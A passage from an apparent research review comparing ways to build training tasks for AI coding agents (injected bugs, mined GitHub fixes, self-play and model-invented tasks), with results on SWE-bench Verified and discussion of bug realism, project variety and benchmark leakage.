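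Chen and colleagues ran four newer models on several kinds of bug, all made in the files that SWE-bench Verified fixes had changed. The models solved 70% to 97% of the original SWE-bench Verified tasks, 32% to 48% of the SWE-at-Scale tasks, and 17% to 37% of those from the variant that first describes the bug in words. Harder bugs could explain the lower scores, but the models may also remember the benchmark's fixes, which would raise the first range, and vague issue texts could lower the other two.

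Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *FrogNano* how much the wording of an issue matters. They wrote three issue texts for one task in a data-analysis library and kept the code, reference solution and tests the same. The task was to find the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data. The first text didn't say whether points on the edge of the interval count, and their small model failed every attempt. The second text specified this, and the model passed half the time. The third named the class, the method, an input that fails and the resulting error, and the model passed every time.

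### Kinds of fault

The case against deliberate injection is that programmers don't break their code on purpose. Real bugs usually arise while someone is changing the program for another reason, and the failure may appear far from the edit. Sonwane and colleagues argue that injected bugs tend to be short changes in one place that break the nearest test, and that an agent trained on them may handle real bugs poorly.

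To test this, the researchers had a model sort bugs from each collection into types. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions, as one would expect from rules that swap `if` blocks and remove conditionals. The feature-addition bugs were spread more evenly across types, and the researchers judged their distribution close to those of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench.

An even spread of bug types isn't necessarily realistic. Chen and colleagues sorted more than 13,000 old fixes in a similar way and tried to balance the types, but logic errors and mismatched interfaces between parts of a program remained the most common because they are common in real projects. A collection with many logic errors may therefore be partly realistic.

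Chen and colleagues also had three software engineers, each with at least three years' experience, compare injected bugs with real ones from the same context. The engineers saw each bug with its issue text and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in real development. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the injected bug about half the time. They chose it in 51.8% of pairs for the best version of SWE-smith's blind rewrites, 55.9% for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for its variant. They chose bugs from LM Modify, where a model edits a function to break it, much less often.

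Some artificial bugs seemed more real to the engineers than real ones did, presumably because the engineers were judging what a typical bug looks like, and real bugs are often atypical. The result still supports part of Sonwane and colleagues' argument, because blind rewrites, which introduce bugs by accident, looked more natural than deliberate edits.

### Repairs and other work

Besides fixing bugs, programmers add features, speed up slow code and reorganise it. Injection is badly suited to such tasks because its reference solution is the code as it was before the bug was injected. The main exception is feature deletion, where the agent rebuilds a feature that was removed from the project. R2E-Gym's commits include some improvements as well as bug fixes.

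Kim and colleagues use a different approach, in which a model studies a working project and invents a change to it. The model writes the issue text, a reference solution and hidden tests, and the tests must fail on the current code. Nothing has to break first, so the original code doesn't contain the answer, and neither does a public fix unless the project happens to make the same change. In the first of five rounds, 85% of the tasks were bug fixes. For the last round, the researchers switched to a stronger model and aimed for harder tasks, and the mix changed a great deal:

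| Kind of task in the last round | Share |
|---|---|
| Bug fix | 40.7% |
| New feature | 24.0% |
| Reorganising code | 17.0% |
| Making code faster | 12.4% |
| Moving to another library or version | 5.9% |

These tasks are more varied than most injected bugs, but no user asked for the changes, and the model that generated each task also set the criteria for solving it.

### Projects and languages

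The collections differ more in their number of projects than in almost anything else:

| Collection | Main source of tasks | Projects | Tasks per project | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | mined | 11 | 222 | Python |
| R2E-Gym, training set | commits | 10 | 458 | Python |
| SWE-smith, 2025 | injected | 128 | 392 | Python |
| SWE-rebench | mined | 3,468 | 6 | mainly Python |
| SWE-rebench V2 | mined | 3,617 | 9 | 20 |
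| SWE-Lego | mined and injected | 3,251 | 10 | mainly Python |

A bug can go into any project that somebody has managed to install and test, so injection isn't limited to the modest number of projects in SWE-smith. Tao and colleagues used more than 3,000 projects that SWE-rebench had already set up, and Qwen did something similar in over nine languages. The variety of injected bugs therefore depends heavily on earlier work by people who mined real ones.

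Drawing training data from more projects seems to help. *SWE-smith* trained four models, each on 700 successful attempts at fixing rule-based bugs, with the attempts drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, so going from 50 to 100 adds about as much as going from 4 to 8. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in the model that makes the bugs. With the number of training examples fixed at 2,000, it produced a wider range of bug types when the examples came from 100 projects than when they came from 5.

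Variety helps less if the agent will work on only one project. The SWE-smith team made bugs in a late-2021 version of the mathematics library SymPy and trained a small model on 700 successful attempts to fix them. On 22 later SymPy tasks, this model solved 21.2%, while a model trained on 700 attempts from 100 projects solved 13.6%. Those percentages fit 14 and 9 successes in 66 attempts each, so the evidence is weak. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on Django. A model trained on 8,000 attempts from Django matched its teacher on that project, while a model trained on general data didn't, even with twice as many attempts.

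Both libraries are in SWE-bench. A training set that includes a benchmark's own projects can therefore raise the score for reasons unrelated to how realistic its bugs are.

### What older research found about artificial faults

Software researchers were asking whether artificial bugs resemble real ones long before coding agents existed. Mutation testing judges a program's tests by how many small artificial faults (mutants) they detect, so it is informative only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults.

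Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants, which are small injected bugs, with 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, a test that caught the fault also caught mutants that the other tests missed. Most of the remaining faults had no such link to any mutant, and some of these involved a wrong algorithm or code that shouldn't have been there.

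This is good evidence that small artificial faults can measure the quality of tests, but it doesn't show whether they are good for training models. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-Based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied models that read code and flag likely bugs. Detectors trained on injected bugs could reach 90% accuracy on more injected bugs, but on real projects fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. Training first on injected bugs and then on real ones gave much better results.

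The comparison with repair agents is imperfect. One reason the detectors failed is that bugs are rare in ordinary code but were common in their training data, so they raised far too many false alarms. A repair agent starts with a known problem and, unlike the detectors, can run the program to check its answer. But the detectors also failed because the injected bugs differed from real ones, and that could affect agents too.

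### Training on different kinds of injected bug

SWE-smith provides the cleanest comparison between bug types. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each of four types, then fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful attempts at each type and tested the four models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Kind of bug | Successful attempts collected | Resolve rate after training |
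|---|---|---|
| Model-made modification | 802 | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| Rule-based change | 745 | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Blind rewrite | 507 | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Reversed pull request | 557 | 9.2% (±1.7) |

The last three are too close to separate, since 0.6 points is three tasks out of 500. This is surprising because reversed pull requests recreate bugs that people had, while a rule that shuffles the lines of a function creates bugs that no programmer would write. If realism mattered greatly for this kind of training, the gap should have been wider.

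Model-made modifications did worse, although only the reversed pull requests beat them by more than the stated margins. The model-made modifications are also the largest group in SWE-smith, and they may have done worse because they are repetitive.

The team also tested whether training on harder tasks produces better agents. They trained a model to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard, using the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified, and its ratings matched the human label on 68% of tasks it hadn't seen. The ratings reflected difficulty for Claude, which solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. But training on harder tasks had no clear benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on 500 successful attempts each, the resolve rates from the easiest mix to the hardest were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%.

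### Real and synthetic tasks in imitation training

*R2E-Gym* compares two models, one trained on 400 attempts at tasks with real GitHub issues and the other on 400 attempts at tasks with model-written issue texts and tests. The first solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 27.8%, a difference of one task. People could easily mistake this result for proof that synthetic tasks are as good as real ones.

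The comparison varied how the bugs were described and how the repairs were tested, and on those points it agrees with SWE-smith's experiment on issue texts. Because the bugs in both sets came from real development, it can't show whether agents learn as much from injected bugs as from historical ones.

R2E-Gym also beat SWE-Gym, with 34.4% against 20.6% for models with 32 billion parameters, but its model learned from 3,321 successful attempts and SWE-Gym's from 491. When the SWE-smith team trained a model on 500 attempts, it reached 28.2%, about 8 points above SWE-Gym's result and 0.7 points above R2E-Gym's result with a similar number of attempts. In this comparison, injected bugs trained agents at least as well, but the three projects ran their agents with different software, which can easily change a score by several points.

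Sonwane and colleagues designed their experiment to show that accidental bugs are better than deliberate ones. They first fine-tuned a model on 5,621 successful attempts at R2E-Gym and SWE-smith tasks, then continued with about 1,200 attempts from a single source. They ran each model three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 32 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 49.9% | 41.1% |
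| Then more R2E-Gym | 50.7% | not tested |
| Then more SWE-smith | 50.5% | not tested |
| Then deliberately planted bugs | 49.9% | not tested |
| Then feature-addition bugs | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning on feature-addition bugs | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| One larger mixture of R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and feature-addition bugs | 54.6% | 45.3% |

Of the four additions to the training data, feature-addition bugs helped the larger model most, beating R2E-Gym's historical bugs by 1.2 points. Training the smaller model to imitate attempts at fixing them lowered its score by 0.7 points. If feature-addition bugs have a special benefit, it should be in learning to repair faults that span several files. On the benchmark's 40 multi-file tasks, the larger model succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts after training on them, compared with 3 after training on either R2E-Gym or SWE-smith. These counts are too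 low to rank the sources, but they don't support the idea that larger artificial bugs prepare an agent for larger real ones.

In their ICLR abstract, Sonwane and colleagues claim a bigger advantage for feature-addition bugs, of over 4% compared with existing bugs from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. But that baseline mixes injected and historical bugs, so the result doesn't show how feature-addition bugs compare with real bugs alone.

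SWE-at-Scale doesn't show whether its manufactured bugs train agents as well as real ones do. Chen and colleagues trained the model that makes the bugs but didn't train a repair agent on them.

### Whether the task needs a bug

Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, dropped most of what the other methods share. They pick a function at random and tell a teacher model that the function has a certain type of problem, chosen from a list of 51, although nobody has put a bug there. The teacher looks through the code and makes a change, often tidying the code or improving its documentation, and then writes a description of the change in the style of a pull request. In a second attempt, they give the teacher only the description, and it tries to reproduce the change.

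The pipeline runs no tests and instead calculates the share of lines in the first patch that also appear in the second, so repeating six of ten lines scores 0.6. The researchers found that, at least with the amounts of data they tried, this check worked as well as checking with tests, and its strictness had little effect on the trained model. The vague tasks also trained a model as well as tasks about bugs did. Their model with 32 billion parameters solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2% when it could read twice as much text at once. They estimate that their method reaches SWE-smith's performance at 1/57 of the cost.

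A result from Tao and colleagues also supports this. When they added about 4,000 attempts in which the teacher had found the right files but failed to fix the bug, the trained model's resolve rate rose from 41.0% to 42.2%.

The source of the bugs probably makes so little difference in most of these experiments because a model that imitates a stronger one mostly learns working habits, such as searching a project, reproducing a problem, editing a file and checking the result. It can pick up these habits from almost any task, including one with a wrong solution. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model has no teacher to imitate and learns only from its rewards.

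### Real and synthetic tasks in reinforcement learning

Wei and colleagues report the most direct comparison. They trained one model by self-play and another on tasks with issue texts and tests that people had written or selected. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, used the same container images and received 150 updates. Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, and it stayed ahead of the other model throughout training. Both benchmarks use written issues, although the self-play model had trained only with test changes as its instructions.

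This is a strong result for manufactured tasks, but it compares two whole training systems. The self-play model also learned to make bugs, which required finding the tests and working out what each part of a project does. When the researchers trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, it did worse than full self-play. Some of the advantage therefore came from the changing supply of tasks or the practice in making them, rather than from the bugs themselves. The researchers also estimated the noise in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points.

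The type of bug mattered more here than in most of the imitation experiments. Simply asking the model to introduce bugs gave the worst results, removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining removal with the reversal of old changes worked best. Real code history therefore seems useful even for a system designed to work without it.

Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on about 1,500 invented tasks over five rounds. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 37.2% to 61.5%. After each round, they tested new tasks on the latest version of the model and rewrote or dropped those that were too easy or too hard. For most rounds, they aimed for tasks that the model solved about half the time.

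They also trained on up to 1,500 mined tasks, filtered to keep those the model could solve some of the time. But they tailored only the invented tasks to the model as it improved, so this comparison can't separate the effect of using invented tasks from the effect of keeping them at the right difficulty. Being able to adjust difficulty is still a practical advantage of invented tasks, because a trainer can rewrite them but can mostly only keep or discard mined ones.

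### Mixing the sources

Trainers can combine mined tasks with injected bugs. Tao and colleagues started with mined tasks and added injected bugs from the same projects, and the resolve rate rose as they added more. They conclude that mined tasks provide most of the benefit and that injected ones add to it cheaply. But the injected bugs also made the training set larger, and the researchers didn't compare adding them with adding the same number of mined tasks. The experiment does show that injected bugs are useful once the supply of mined tasks has run out, as it has for most trainers.

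The best result in Sonwane and colleagues' table came from a mixture too, but again from the largest training set.

Tao and colleagues also decided against reversed pull requests, because they found the resulting data worse than tasks mined directly from the old versions. SWE-smith's reversed pull requests may therefore be slightly weak substitutes for real bugs, so the close scores in its comparison of bug types may understate how much agents can learn from mined tasks.

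Developers of commercial and open models use both injected and real bugs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns real commits into a large portion of the repair tasks for two coding models. The pipeline keeps 30,000 to 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 commits and can limit each project to one task for variety. Qwen used mined pull requests alongside its 800,000 injected bugs.

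The Qwen team also warns that heavy use of synthetic data can greatly improve a model on the tasks it targets, but may make the model too specialised, reduce the variety of its responses and leave it less able to adapt to other tasks later. The team therefore tried to use as little synthetic data as it could while still teaching the model to handle common requests. The warning covers a middle stage of training whose data included both attempts to fix injected bugs and other material, such as generated questions and answers, so it isn't specifically about the bugs. Still, training on thousands of tasks that each ask for one function to be restored seems a plausible way to make an agent too narrow.

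### How far the scores can be trusted

The differences between task sources are mostly small, and other choices have much larger effects. Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned one model on attempts by GPT-5 and another on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 had solved more of the practice tasks, but the model trained on its attempts scored only 31.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while the one trained on Claude's scored 49.9%. The researchers think this is because GPT-5 wrote so little explanation between its actions. Kim and colleagues raised their untrained model's score from 8.3% to 37.2% just by giving it simpler tools. Both differences are several times larger than any gap between kinds of bug in SWE-smith's experiment.

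Leaks in the benchmark can also distort comparisons between training sources. Tao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% on the older SWE-bench Verified containers, which included later commits, and 52.6% on the repaired ones. Scores from before September 2025 may therefore include some answers that models looked up in those commits. If training on one source led a model to search the commit history more often, that source would have appeared better than it was.

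The benchmark may also favour synthetic tasks because of how their issues are worded. SWE-smith's issue writer imitates samples from SWE-bench Verified, and Shen and colleagues' does much the same, so models trained on these issues are tested on ones written in a familiar style. The samples don't reveal any solutions, but models trained on differently worded issues lack this familiarity.

SWE-bench Verified also contains only Python tasks from 12 projects, most of them small repairs. Its scores don't show whether a training set helps an agent work in other languages or build features, and they wouldn't reveal the narrowness that Qwen warns about. A large share of the manufactured bugs also require small Python repairs, so this test suits them.

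Most of the trained models are far weaker than current ones. The models in SWE-smith's comparison of bug types solved fewer than one task in ten, whereas Jiang and colleagues report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. A weak model can learn something from almost any working example, but a strong one may fix a one-function bug on every attempt, and in reinforcement learning a model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all succeed. GPT-5, released in 2025, already solved 77.5% of the SWE-smith tasks that Sonwane and colleagues gave it, but only 53.4% of the feature-addition bugs. Differences in bug size and difficulty that hardly mattered for a 7-billion-parameter model could determine whether a collection is useful for training a current one.
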